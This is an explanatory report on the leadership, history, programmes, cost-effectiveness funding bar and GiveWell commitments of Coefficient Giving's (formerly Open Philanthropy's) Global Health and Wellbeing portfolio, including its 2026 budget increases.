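# Leadership and Budget of Global Health and Wellbeing at Open Philanthropy, Now Coefficient Giving

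## What the Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio is

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving divides its grantmaking into two portfolios, one of which is Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW). Otis Reid leads GHW. Emily Oehlsen, who used to lead it, is now the organisation's president and leads its work on AI and biosecurity.

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Its staff research problems, look for people who could make progress on them, and recommend grants for wealthy donors to fund, chiefly Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are*, it has directed over $7 billion in grants since 2014. Its Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) portfolio aims to improve the lives of people and animals, mostly those alive today, through health, development, policy and farm animal welfare. The other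 portfolio, Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR), aims to reduce the risk of worldwide disasters, chiefly from advanced AI and engineered pathogens.

### From GiveWell Labs to two portfolios

When Tuna and Moskovitz began to think seriously about giving, most people told them to follow their passions. Tuna said in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), that this advice "didn't get us very far". They turned instead to GiveWell, which Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky had launched in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence. In 2011 GiveWell and the couple's new foundation, Good Ventures, started a joint project called GiveWell Labs. GiveWell kept recommending proven global health charities to donors of all sizes, while the Labs team could consider any cause in any country, with a few very large donors in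 mind. By 2013, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the Labs team was exploring scientific research and global catastrophic risks. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. It explained that most staff already worked for only one of the two organizations, and that its more debatable grants could damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial. It chose to become a limited liability company rather than a private foundation. That meant giving up a tax deduction on its running costs but left staff freer to recommend things other than grants to charities, such as money for advocacy groups or investments like an earlier one in Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based meat.

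The division into two portfolios dates from 2021, when Alexander Berger became co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Karnofsky had increasingly focused on the very long-run future and Berger already led most of the other work, so the promotion formalized an existing split. Staff had been calling Berger's half "near-termist", but Open Philanthropy replaced that term with "Global Health and Wellbeing" because it wrongly implied a lack of concern for future generations.

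The two teams differed mainly in the evidence they required. Berger's team gave more weight to precedent and track record, expected to know within about ten years whether its work had helped, and judged grants by how much they improved health or wellbeing. Karnofsky's "longtermist" team judged grants by how much they raised the chance of a good future lasting a very long time, and some of its premises might remain unclear for decades. The division was never strict, since GHW also funded policy and science work with a low chance of success. By early 2024 the longtermist side had become GCR, and Open Philanthropy had a managing director for each portfolio, both under Berger.

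### Who supplies the money, who advises and who approves

Good Ventures supplies most of the money. It has no staff of its own, and Coefficient Giving does the work a foundation's employees would otherwise do. GiveWell is a separate organisation that researches global health programmes and recommends the most cost-effective ones to Coefficient Giving and many other donors.

A typical grant starts with a Coefficient Giving investigator, who talks to a possible recipient, spends one to three months looking into the proposal, and writes up the case for a manager and senior leadership. If they agree, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to the legal entity that will pay it, which does its own due diligence and gives formal approval. The payer may be Good Ventures, one of Coefficient Giving's own affiliates, or an outside organization that manages donors' charitable accounts. The payer can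 legally refuse, but in practice the internal decision is the one that counts. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5% of the grants that passed the internal stage were paid, and most of the exceptions fell through because the recipient asked to cancel or postpone. In the GiveWell Labs years, by contrast, the researchers assessed possible grants jointly with Good Ventures and, as Open Philanthropy put it at the time, left it "the final call".

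Tuna and Moskovitz now exert their influence at board level. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the company that employs the grant investigators has a Board of Managers with four members: Tuna, who chairs it, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger. A sister nonprofit employs most of the researchers, and its board has the same members except that it has Rakesh Mehta instead of Hassenfeld. Open Philanthropy set up the Board of Managers in 2017 to oversee and direct the organisation, much as a board of directors would. Managers and senior leadership approve ordinary grants. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures and has separate staff, but its direction is much less independent because the couple, who provide most of the money, hold half the seats on the board.

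GiveWell is more separate from Coefficient Giving. It has its own finances, staff and governing body, and it caps the support it takes from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). But the boards overlap. Tuna sits on GiveWell's, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Until now, GiveWell has recommended individual grants and Coefficient Giving has funded them directly, but this is about to change for part of the money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that $2 billion for malaria will go to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself.

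### What the portfolio contains

Reid oversees funds for policy advocacy, global health and development, and ending the worst practices on factory farms, according to Coefficient Giving's profile *Otis Reid*. The most conventional part of the portfolio pays to deliver cheap, well-tested health goods on GiveWell's recommendation: bednets, antimalarial medicine, vaccinations, and chlorine for village water. In 2026, $62.6 million went to the charity Malaria Consortium to hand out more than 16 million nets in four Nigerian states. Such grants account for most spending by Coefficient Giving's *Global Health & Wellbeing Opportunities* fund, which has given more than $1.5 billion. The fund also makes trial grants in fields that might later get their own fund. The Global Growth Fund, which covers economic growth, began that way.

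Other programmes try to develop new health products or change what governments do. In global health research, the organisation helped to pay for late-stage trials of R21, a malaria vaccine now reaching children at scale, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) mentions a newer fund for a vaccine against Strep A bacteria. One fund covers air quality, and another covers aid policy, meaning how much aid rich countries give and how well they spend it. In September 2026 the organisation added a $165 million Health Aid Transition Fund (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It will advise poorer countries on which donor-funded health programmes to keep, after total aid fell by more than 20% in 2025.

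Lead poisoning shows why a small field can attract this kind of funder. Coefficient Giving (2025) noted that around a million deaths a year are attributable to lead, yet philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem before its Lead Exposure Action Fund opened in 2024. That was less than 1% of what went to tuberculosis or to malaria. Progress can also be quick. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had dropped by roughly 30%.

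Farm animal welfare is the only area in the portfolio whose beneficiaries are not human. Grantees press companies to improve conditions for the animals in their supply chains, and Coefficient Giving says the work has improved the lives of over 3 billion animals.

The portfolio's programmes have changed over time. In 2021, Berger's half of Open Philanthropy included criminal justice reform alongside global health and development, scientific research and farm animals. By June 2025, the GHW section of the organisation's team page no longer listed criminal justice reform. Its newer entries included global public health policy, a programme on effective giving and careers, and Abundance & Growth, which backs housing construction and faster scientific and economic progress. Scientific research and global health research were still separate programmes then, but are now one fund. Caleb Watney, the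 organisation's first managing director of public policy, now oversees Abundance & Growth along with US AI policy. GHW totals for different years may therefore cover different programmes.

### Why one funder backs such different causes

Coefficient Giving funds bednets, hen welfare and AI safety together because of a policy it calls worldview diversification, which means dividing money among different moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving it all to the one that currently looks best. The standard example is chickens. Karnofsky (2016) observed in *Worldview Diversification* that some people think a chicken has essentially no moral significance compared with a human, while others would put it at 1–10% of a human's or higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1,000 could buy either a given improvement in one person's life or an equally large improvement in the lives of each of 1,000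 caged hens. Someone who counts a hen at 1% of a person should rate the second grant ten times as good as the first, while someone who counts a hen at zero should rate it worthless. More research on cages would not resolve this disagreement, so a funder that finds both views plausible gives something to each.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* sets out a serious case against dividing the budget among worldviews. An investor who knew which stock would do best would buy only that stock. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but philanthropy has no real equivalent of bankruptcy, so a funder could back its best guess and accept the chance of being wrong. Coefficient Giving's main answer is that the worldviews differ on what counts as good, and that there is no neutral scale for judging one better than another. It admits that this position is controversial in philosophy, and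 that a divided budget will achieve less than the maximum by any single standard.

Its second answer relies less on philosophy. Each outlook offers a limited number of excellent grants, and once those are funded, each further dollar does less good, so spreading money across outlooks can do more good in total. A reader who rejects the first argument can accept this one, but it justifies a split only to the extent that the favoured outlook runs short of good grants.

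Coefficient Giving currently works with four worldviews, one of which, Global Health and Wellbeing, shares its name with the portfolio. That worldview favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people. The portfolio also includes farm animal welfare, which belongs to an "animal-inclusive" worldview, and scientific research, which fits a third worldview that stresses scientific and technological progress. The fourth worldview corresponds to Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR).

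### The change of name

The organisation renamed itself mainly because it had begun to advise more donors. Outsiders tended to treat Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing, which became less accurate over time. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and over $200 million in 2025 (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), about a fifth of that year's total of over $1 billion. Most of their money over the two years went to global health causes, the Associated Press reported in *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). The move to many donors has therefore mattered more for GHW than for GCR so far.

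There were also smaller reasons for the name change. "Open" had partly stood for unusual transparency, but Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledged that practices such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert had not scaled well as the staff grew. People also confused the organisation with others. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, Gertler (2025) wrote that some journalists thought its staff were part of OpenAI and some would-be grantees thought they were dealing with the Open Society Foundations.

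In practice, internal programmes became funds that several donors can pay into. Each fund now has its own page, which names the contributors who agree to be named and features a selection of grants. These selections replaced a single central database, making it harder for outsiders to add up a portfolio's grants. Coefficient Giving kept its mission, its commitment to worldview diversification, its emphasis on cost-effectiveness and its practice of choosing causes that are important, neglected and tractable. It also said it would expand its partnership with Good Ventures.

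Letting donors choose individual funds may shift the overall allocation of money away from what Coefficient Giving would recommend. Gertler acknowledged this and wrote that the organisation was comfortable with it, adding that Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving and that all the work it had been funding should continue. Forum readers objected more to the new name. Several found it nerdy or hard to remember, and one argued that organisations in the movement rename themselves too often and lose a lot of money and recognition by doing so. Coefficient Giving has defended the name publicly, explaining that a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it and that it would have kept the old name if it had not found one it loved.

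The division between GHW and GCR survived the rename. Reid's title still includes the name of the GHW portfolio, and Coefficient Giving's profile *George Rosenfeld* describes a deputy director who helps Oehlsen lead "the Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio". Donors now see a list of funds, but most of the staff who run them still report to the head of one of the two portfolios.

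## Who has led the portfolio and who leads it now

Three people have led GHW. Alexander Berger ran it until July 2023, serving as co-chief executive for the last two years. Emily Oehlsen then led it until Open Philanthropy made her president, a promotion it announced on 6 March 2025. Otis Reid has led the portfolio since then. All three started at the organisation by researching which causes it should enter.

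### Alexander Berger

Berger volunteered at GiveWell during a summer break and joined as its fifth employee in July 2011, after finishing his studies, according to the EA Forum page *Alexander Berger*. He helped found GiveWell Labs, researched possible new causes for it, and then took charge of its US policy grants.

Some of Berger's early policy grants went to housing. In the early and mid-2010s, many academics thought that zoning rules made homes more expensive, but almost nobody campaigned on the issue. He made small grants to two Californian groups and to the first conference of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more housebuilding. These were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder. Berger recalled in 2026 that the grants had not looked especially promising at the time. Groups that the organisation funds have since helped win a state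 housing law in California and a large rezoning in New York City, which city planners expect to produce 80,000 new homes over 15 years. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the grants, since reforms on that scale have many backers.

When Berger became co-chief executive in June 2021, he was overseeing around $175 million in grants a year, according to a podcast introduction that Good Ventures reposted. He also led the research fellows who looked for new causes. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger aimed to open several searches that year for people to lead work on those causes. Karnofsky continued to oversee AI, biosecurity and efforts to bring more people into work on the long-run future. Each man reported directly to the board, so no single executive managed both halves.

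That arrangement ended on 27 July 2023, when Berger became sole chief executive. He had already run the whole organisation during Karnofsky's leave of absence. Karnofsky wanted to work only on AI and became Director of AI Strategy, as he explained in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023). He left in April 2024.

### Emily Oehlsen

The same announcement made Oehlsen managing director, in charge of all of GHW, a little over two years after she joined. She had previously worked on policy and research at the AI company DeepMind and at Uber, and had studied economics as a graduate student at Oxford. Berger wrote in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* in early 2024 that she joined the GHW cause prioritisation team as a research fellow in April 2021 and became its co-leader in March 2022. By about the start of 2023 she was running the whole portfolio on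 an interim basis, which she did for roughly six months before she got the title.

Karnofsky singled out her work on the $150 million Regranting Challenge, which Open Philanthropy launched in 2022 to fund other grantmakers' projects outside its own programmes. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported mixed results. The challenge was supporting a mid-stage trial of MTBVAC, a tuberculosis vaccine, through the Gates Foundation, and the trial gave its first doses in February 2025. The existing vaccine is more than a century old and only partly protects children. But the challenge's largest recipient, Development Innovation Ventures, was part of the US government's aid agency, and turmoil at the agency in early 2025 had halted its work. Berger still had high confidence in the team.

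As head of GHW, Oehlsen also oversaw its expansion into innovation policy, global health research and development, and global public health policy. Open Philanthropy (2024) described the public health programme as policy work on South Asian air quality, lead exposure, alcohol and suicide prevention.

The work on lead grew into the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which Oehlsen helped to launch in 2024. It was Open Philanthropy's first pooled fund, meaning several donors combined their money and let the organisation's staff choose the grants. Good Ventures, the Gates Foundation and others supplied $104 million to be spent over four years. Berger thought pooling took more work at the start, because staff had to write an investment case and recruit donors. But programme officers could then decide quickly, and a charity could go to one funder instead of raising money from many.

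Oehlsen oversaw the allocation of more than $900 million while leading GHW, according to Berger's count in March 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen* gives a larger total of over $2 billion, which covers every team she has managed since joining, including those working on AI and biosecurity.

Oehlsen's start as president is harder to date than her appointment as managing director. Berger announced it on 6 March 2025 in his review of the previous year, and Klemin (2025) included it in the organisation's first newsletter of 2025, but neither said when it took effect. The newsletter listed it next to the arrival of a new director of partnerships, who had started in December 2024. Berger later wrote that at the beginning of 2025 the other members of the leadership team had been in their roles for less than six months. Oehlsen may therefore have become president in late 2024. Cari Tuna,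 the previous president, became chair and kept the same responsibilities.

Oehlsen has overseen biosecurity since mid-2024 and AI since March 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, she says she began leading both fields 18 months earlier. That matches the start of her AI work but leaves out her earlier months on biosecurity.

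In March 2025 she still oversaw part of GHW's work, the science and global health research programmes, which had belonged to Berger's half of the organisation in 2021. VoxDev's *Emily Oehlsen*, a biography from her time as president of Open Philanthropy, lists them alongside the whole GCR portfolio. Her current profile mentions only AI and biosecurity as her present work, so she probably no longer oversees those programmes.

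### Otis Reid

Reid, like Oehlsen, is an economist who joined in 2021 and started by investigating new causes. He earned his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. His research covered anti-corruption efforts and political behaviour, and included fieldwork in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He then worked at BlueLabs, which analyses data for political campaigns. Reid told MIT Economics' *Alumni spotlight* (2026) that these jobs all involved using data to make better decisions, but that economics alone could not settle questions such as whether a new vaccine technology was promising.

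Before he led GHW, Reid ran its cause prioritisation team, which Oehlsen had once helped to lead. Berger credited him with contributing to the research behind programmes on aid policy, lead exposure and economic growth in poorer countries. According to Coefficient Giving, Reid also helped to launch what are now the Air Quality and Global Aid Policy funds. By the time Reid took over the portfolio, Berger and Oehlsen already relied on his advice for its main decisions. He started as managing director and is now executive director.

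The handover interrupted little, as the growth programme shows. Open Philanthropy announced its plans for the programme in October 2024, after Reid had worked on the research behind it. In May 2025, with Reid in charge of GHW, it hired Justin Sandefur from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, to run the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Economic Growth in LMICs Program* (2025) put the programme's budget at at least $40 million over three years. The programme is now called the Global Growth Fund.

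In 2026 Reid and James Snowden, a programme director, also invited outside proposals for "Launchpad Funds", new or expandable funds that would tackle important problems in global health and wellbeing. Another call offered $10–30 million for work on making AI improve people's health and wellbeing, especially among the global poor. GHW's work therefore now includes AI, with the aim of spreading its benefits rather than preventing a catastrophe.

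### The managing directors below them

In 2023, a managing director at Open Philanthropy could head a whole portfolio. At Coefficient Giving, people who run one field or a group of funds now also have the title. Some of them had it before four more managing directors joined in 2026. Klemin called Lewis Bollard, who has led the farm animal work since 2015, a managing director in January 2026, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie is the managing director for biosecurity, on the GCR side.

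Caleb Watney joined first, in July. He had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early on, where he managed work on scientific institutions, skilled immigration and AI. As managing director of public policy, he oversees government relations, US AI policy and the Abundance & Growth Fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran the US AI policy grants, helped recruit Watney and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". The handover is gradual, and Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

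Amanda Glassman became managing director of global health and development policy in September. She oversees the Global Aid Policy and Global Growth funds and the organisation's work on helping countries cope with falling health aid. She spent 13 years at the Center for Global Development and more than a decade at the Inter-American Development Bank, later returning to the bank to advise its president. She will also build a new portfolio, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing the New Leader of Our Work on Global Health and Development* (2026). It will fund efforts to speed up the approval of cost-effective health products and to improve how bodies such as the World Health Organization support governments.

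Anna Bershteyn leads science and global health research and development. Jacob Trefethen previously oversaw the science programmes, also as a managing director, with GHW in his title, according to Coefficient Giving's *Jacob Trefethen*. Coefficient Giving's *Science and Global Health R&D* reports that Bershteyn's fund has made more than 380 grants worth over $550 million, plus over $100 million in social investments. Its staff include Katharine Collins, who co-invented the R21 malaria vaccine as a graduate student, and Ray Kennedy. In December 2026, Kennedy and Klemin (2026), in *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund*, introduced a $135 million fund, which Kennedy will lead, to test old, cheap medicines against new diseases.

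Joe Huston, managing director of philanthropic advisory, manages relations with donors rather than a grantmaking area. He leads the partnerships team, which grew from two people to ten during 2025, and is expanding the organisation's advice to major philanthropists. Coefficient Giving's advertisement for his job, *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*, offered a seat on the leadership team.

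Watney's and Huston's posts both cover GHW and AI. Matt Clancy, who runs the Abundance & Growth Fund, saw Watney's mix of duties as an advantage because few people know national policymaking both on AI and in the fund's fields. Huston's team advises donors on causes from global health to AI safety. Glassman's and Bershteyn's remits fall within GHW, although Oehlsen once oversaw both Bershteyn's science programmes and GCR.

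Coefficient Giving has said more about these roles than about who manages them. When it announced Glassman's appointment, it quoted Reid, who oversees the areas her funds fall within, but did not name her manager. Oehlsen mentioned hiring Watney when describing the AI team's growth, which suggests that he works with her on AI policy at least, but does not establish whether he reports to her, Reid or Berger.

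### How Berger changed his mind about AI

Berger, the chief executive, now oversees both portfolios, having spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and wellbeing. In his 2026 letter he wrote that he had always been glad colleagues were working on AI risk, but had at first been sceptical that the work was as important or tractable as they believed.

He also underestimated the speed of AI progress. At the start of each of the last few years, he accepted that progress might stay fast but "on some level" expected it to slow down, and it didn't. By March 2026 he thought that people who expected very capable AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and he had come to see rapid progress as normal. He pointed to measurements such as the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, which was increasing at an accelerating rate. He was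 still wary of his own reasoning, because people who assume a trend will continue can also drive financial bubbles.

A year earlier, Berger had admitted that this kind of misjudgement affected grants. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, but he concluded that it should have expanded this funding sooner. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and its earlier grants in the field had been disappointing. Berger thought the organisation had been too slow to see that better AI systems were making such research more useful by letting researchers test predicted dangers on real models.

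He changed his mind more about the facts than the ethics. He did not say he had come to value future generations more, or people in poor countries less. He also did not present the change as a reason to shrink global health work, and in the same letter he wrote that nearly every fund would have a higher budget in 2026.

### Shared managers and the standing of GHW

Berger and Oehlsen, who now hold the organisation's two most senior executive posts, both learned to manage grants in global health and led GHW before they took charge of AI work. The 2021 structure separated the two halves of the organisation up to board level. Today one chief executive is responsible for both, and some of the managers below him work on both. This makes it easier to move people and methods between the portfolios, but they do not necessarily share a budget or judge grants in the same way.

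The president, whom Berger called his second-in-command, now oversees the AI and biosecurity work, while GHW is led by an executive director, who ranks lower. A sceptic could read this, along with the previous GHW leader's move to AI, as a demotion for GHW. But there was also a practical reason to move an experienced manager. In early 2024 GCR had only an interim managing director, Howie Lempel, who had joined a month before. By March 2025 only Berger and Oehlsen remained from the previous year's leadership team, and Berger acknowledged that for part of 2024 several interim leaders had been in place at once.

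GHW, by contrast, had a successor ready, and it has gained senior staff since. Glassman and Bershteyn work on its causes, and Watney oversees one of its funds. Its giving has grown too. In the post about expanding AI work, Oehlsen wrote that Coefficient Giving was also "significantly growing" its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. In November 2026 Reid raised the commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. These figures show that the organisation did not cut GHW back after Oehlsen left. They do not prove that GHW has kept its share of the organisation's giving, because other areas may have grown faster.

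## How the portfolio decides what to fund

GHW's staff first choose causes and then choose grants within them. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) described the first task as selecting focus areas by their expected net benefits. To choose grants, staff compare each possible grant with the funding bar, the minimum good per dollar they must expect from it. They also use the bar to help decide how much money goes to GiveWell's recommendations, which have become the portfolio's largest commitment.

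### The funding bar

GHW's unit of value is one extra dollar for someone who earns $50,000 a year. A grant scores 1,000x if each dollar spent does as much good as $1,000 given to people on that income. Coefficient Giving assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. A dollar for someone living on $500 a year therefore counts 100 times as much as a dollar for someone on $50,000.

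To compare health gains with income gains, Open Philanthropy in 2021 valued a year of healthy life at two "natural log units" of income, or $100,000. On a logarithmic scale, a 1% raise counts as about 0.01 units whatever the person's income. For someone earning $50,000, that raise is $500, so a whole unit is worth 100 times as much, or $50,000. A score of 1,000x therefore means one year of healthy life for every $100 spent, and 2,000x means one for every $50.

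Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million vaccination campaign saves 150,000 healthy years, at a cost of about $67 each. If each year is valued at $100,000, the benefit is $15 billion, or 1,500 times the cost, so the campaign scores 1,500x. It would pass a bar of 1,000x but not 2,000x.

The $100,000 figure is a judgement. According to workshop notes from The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, Coefficient Giving's staff drew on several kinds of evidence, including studies of how people trade income against health and estimates of what people will pay to lower their risk of death. Those estimates of the value of a life vary widely. A lower figure would make economic growth programmes look better compared with health programmes, even if the evidence about both stayed the same.

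In *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, Plant (2022) objected that the method in practice compares only two outcomes, higher incomes and added years of life. A grant that mainly makes people happier has no obvious place in it. The workshop notes also list as an open question whether a grant that improves only self-reported wellbeing could plausibly clear the bar.

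### How the bar has moved

The organisation's earlier standard was giving cash to very poor people, which it scored at 100x. In 2019 it raised the standard to roughly 1,000x, because it estimated that GiveWell's top charities still had unfunded work 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash. By then it had given about $100 million each to US policy and to scientific research. A post on Coefficient Giving's website that year predicted that many of those grants would beat 100x but that relatively few would reach 1,000x.

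The 2021 revision also doubled the weight on health relative to income in poor countries, which raised the scores of health grants. As a result, 1,000x is probably easier for a health programme to reach today than it was in 2019.

In October 2023 the bar rose to roughly 2,100x because the available money had shrunk, the organisation had changed how it divided its funds, and staff had found better opportunities. By December 2025 Good Ventures' available assets had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023, but the bar had fallen only to about 2,000x. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), newer programmes such as those on lead and economic growth could use some of the extra money at high returns, so GHW did not need to accept much weaker grants.

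GHW made the large cut on 23 July 2026, when it lowered the bar to about 1,000x, its level in 2022–23. A health programme can now cost twice as much per healthy year gained and still qualify for funding.

### Matching GiveWell's bar

GiveWell has its own cost-effectiveness threshold, written as a multiple of a benchmark that it originally based on giving cash to very poor people. GHW tries to keep its threshold equivalent to GiveWell's. If GiveWell is turning down grants that are more cost-effective than the weakest ones GHW is funding, Coefficient Giving can do more good with the same money by moving some of it to GiveWell.

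Comparing the bars is difficult because the two organisations estimate benefits differently. In 2022 and again in 2025, their researchers scored samples of each other's grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving rated GiveWell's grants 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did, but it rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did, up from 1.27 times in 2022. GiveWell discounts uncertain evidence more heavily, and it may doubt assumptions such as how often policy campaigns succeed. Coefficient Giving could not isolate the cause of the wider gap because both the samples and the researchers had changed.

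Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both teams' views and raised its "fudge factor" from 1.18 to 1.6 to make up for GiveWell's stricter scoring. It also places 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, and it now estimates that 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come through health, up from the 50% it had assumed. The new fudge factor raises the converted score of a GiveWell grant by about 36% and the new health share raises it by about 6%, which compound to a 44% increase.

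With these changes, 9x on GiveWell's scale equals roughly 2,000x on GHW's, and 1,000x on GHW's scale equals roughly 4.5x on GiveWell's. Under the old conversion, 9x would have been about 1,400x, well below GHW's bar at the time. The revision was the main reason GiveWell's recommendations looked good enough for renewed funding in December 2025. A smaller reason was that GiveWell had raised less than forecast from other donors in 2024 ($307 million, against a median forecast of $421 million), which left better grants unfunded. Coefficient Giving admits that the margin of error is substantial. GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons because estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check.

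GiveWell lowered its threshold from 8x to 6x its benchmark earlier in 2026, and expected the change to allow around $90 million in grants that year that it might not otherwise have made. Six times its benchmark is about 1,300x on GHW's scale, still above GHW's new bar. Extra money should let GiveWell fund somewhat less cost-effective grants until its threshold matches GHW's bar. If GiveWell does not lower its threshold further, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own bar or sending GiveWell more money. Most GiveWell grants are well above the threshold. For example, GiveWell rated a $10 million grant for contraceptives in poorer countries at roughly 19 times its benchmark.

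GiveWell can also take in a lot of money before its grants become much less cost-effective. Much of its funding pays for delivering health goods directly, and a bed-net campaign can expand into another province. Advocacy and research programmes are harder to expand because they depend on finding more capable groups and promising ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) also mentions GiveWell's many other donors and the small administrative burden of delegating to a trusted partner. As a result, GiveWell's allocation changes more than other GHW budgets when the bar moves.

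### The commitments to GiveWell

The history of the commitments shows how large those changes can be.

| Announced | GHW's funding bar | Money for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | $300 million for 2021, with a tentative plan for $500 million a year |
| July 2022 | about 1,000x | $350 million for 2022 |
| October 2023 | about 2,100x | $300 million over three years |
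| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $1 billion for 2026, including the earlier $175 million |
| November 2026 | no change announced | $3.5 billion more for 2027 and 2028 |

Open Philanthropy dropped its $500 million plan within a year. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, set that year's total at $350 million, although they expected GiveWell to find about $430 million in opportunities. In 2023, Open Philanthropy decided to return annual support to its 2020 level, according to *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*. GiveWell (2023) noted that Open Philanthropy had already promised roughly 75% of its expected internal GHW spending for 2024 to specific programmes, which left less to redirect. GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025.

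On 30 November 2026, Reid announced $3.5 billion in commitments, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. Adding the $1 billion for 2026 brings the total to $4.5 billion over three years. Committed money is set aside first and granted later. By the day of the announcement, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 GiveWell-recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373.4 million, or 37% of that year's $1 billion.

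The gap is not surprising, because in December 2025, when the commitment was only $175 million, Coefficient Giving already expected practical limits to stop GiveWell from spending it all in 2026. GiveWell's research team has grown from 38 people to 79 in about two years, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion from all donors in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. It has also been receiving money faster than it can assign it, raising $616 million and directing $427 million in its 2025 accounting year (GiveWell 2026). Even so, after the November announcement, GiveWell estimated that it could use at least $9 billion for malaria and over $20 billion for other programmes over six years, and set out to raise at least another $7 billion in the near term.

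### Is the surge one-off?

In July, Coefficient Giving called the rise to $1 billion "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". It expected Good Ventures and other donors to provide much more money for global health later. Each year the best grants get funded first, so funders as a group do the most good by spreading their spending over time. Good Ventures, unlike many of the other donors, has money available now, so it should spend more now and let them take over later. Early spending also gives charities time to hire staff and plan larger programmes. Rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason to spend sooner.

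November's announcement is hard to reconcile with the most obvious meaning of "one-off". Core funding will rise by half in 2027, and the malaria money is additional. Coefficient Giving had already extended the surge in September to cover 2026 and 2027, and Berger's annual letter earlier in the year had mentioned preparing for "even larger growth in 2027 and 2028". "One-off" could still describe several years of high spending that will end when other donors arrive. The announced commitments end in 2028, and Reid gave largely the same reasons in November as in July.

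In July, the expected future money came first among the reasons for the increase, and Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster came third. In November, Reid instead attributed the increase primarily to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster, which he thought the other reasons supported. If the main donors simply prefer a faster pace, high spending could continue after the wait for other donors ends.

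It could also end early, because the expected money depends on the value of some very volatile assets, what share of them goes to philanthropy soon, and what share of that goes to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it anticipates as it is to be low or zero.

### Who chooses the grants

GiveWell researched and recommended Coefficient Giving's largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bednets, for campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. Coefficient Giving supplied $212 million of it from Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2026), and GiveWell supplied the other $64 million. Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for these campaigns.

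GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will pay for 92 million nets and prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death prevented. GiveWell thinks half of the nets would have reached people anyway. If each death prevented adds 60 healthy years, a round number chosen for illustration, the grant scores about 1,450x on deaths alone. Less illness and higher incomes later in life would raise the score.

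Coefficient Giving still decides the total and the disease for the $2 billion that GiveWell itself will grant, while GiveWell decides which programmes receive the money. GiveWell already had some of this freedom in 2023, when Open Philanthropy expected it to spend the $300 million at its own discretion.

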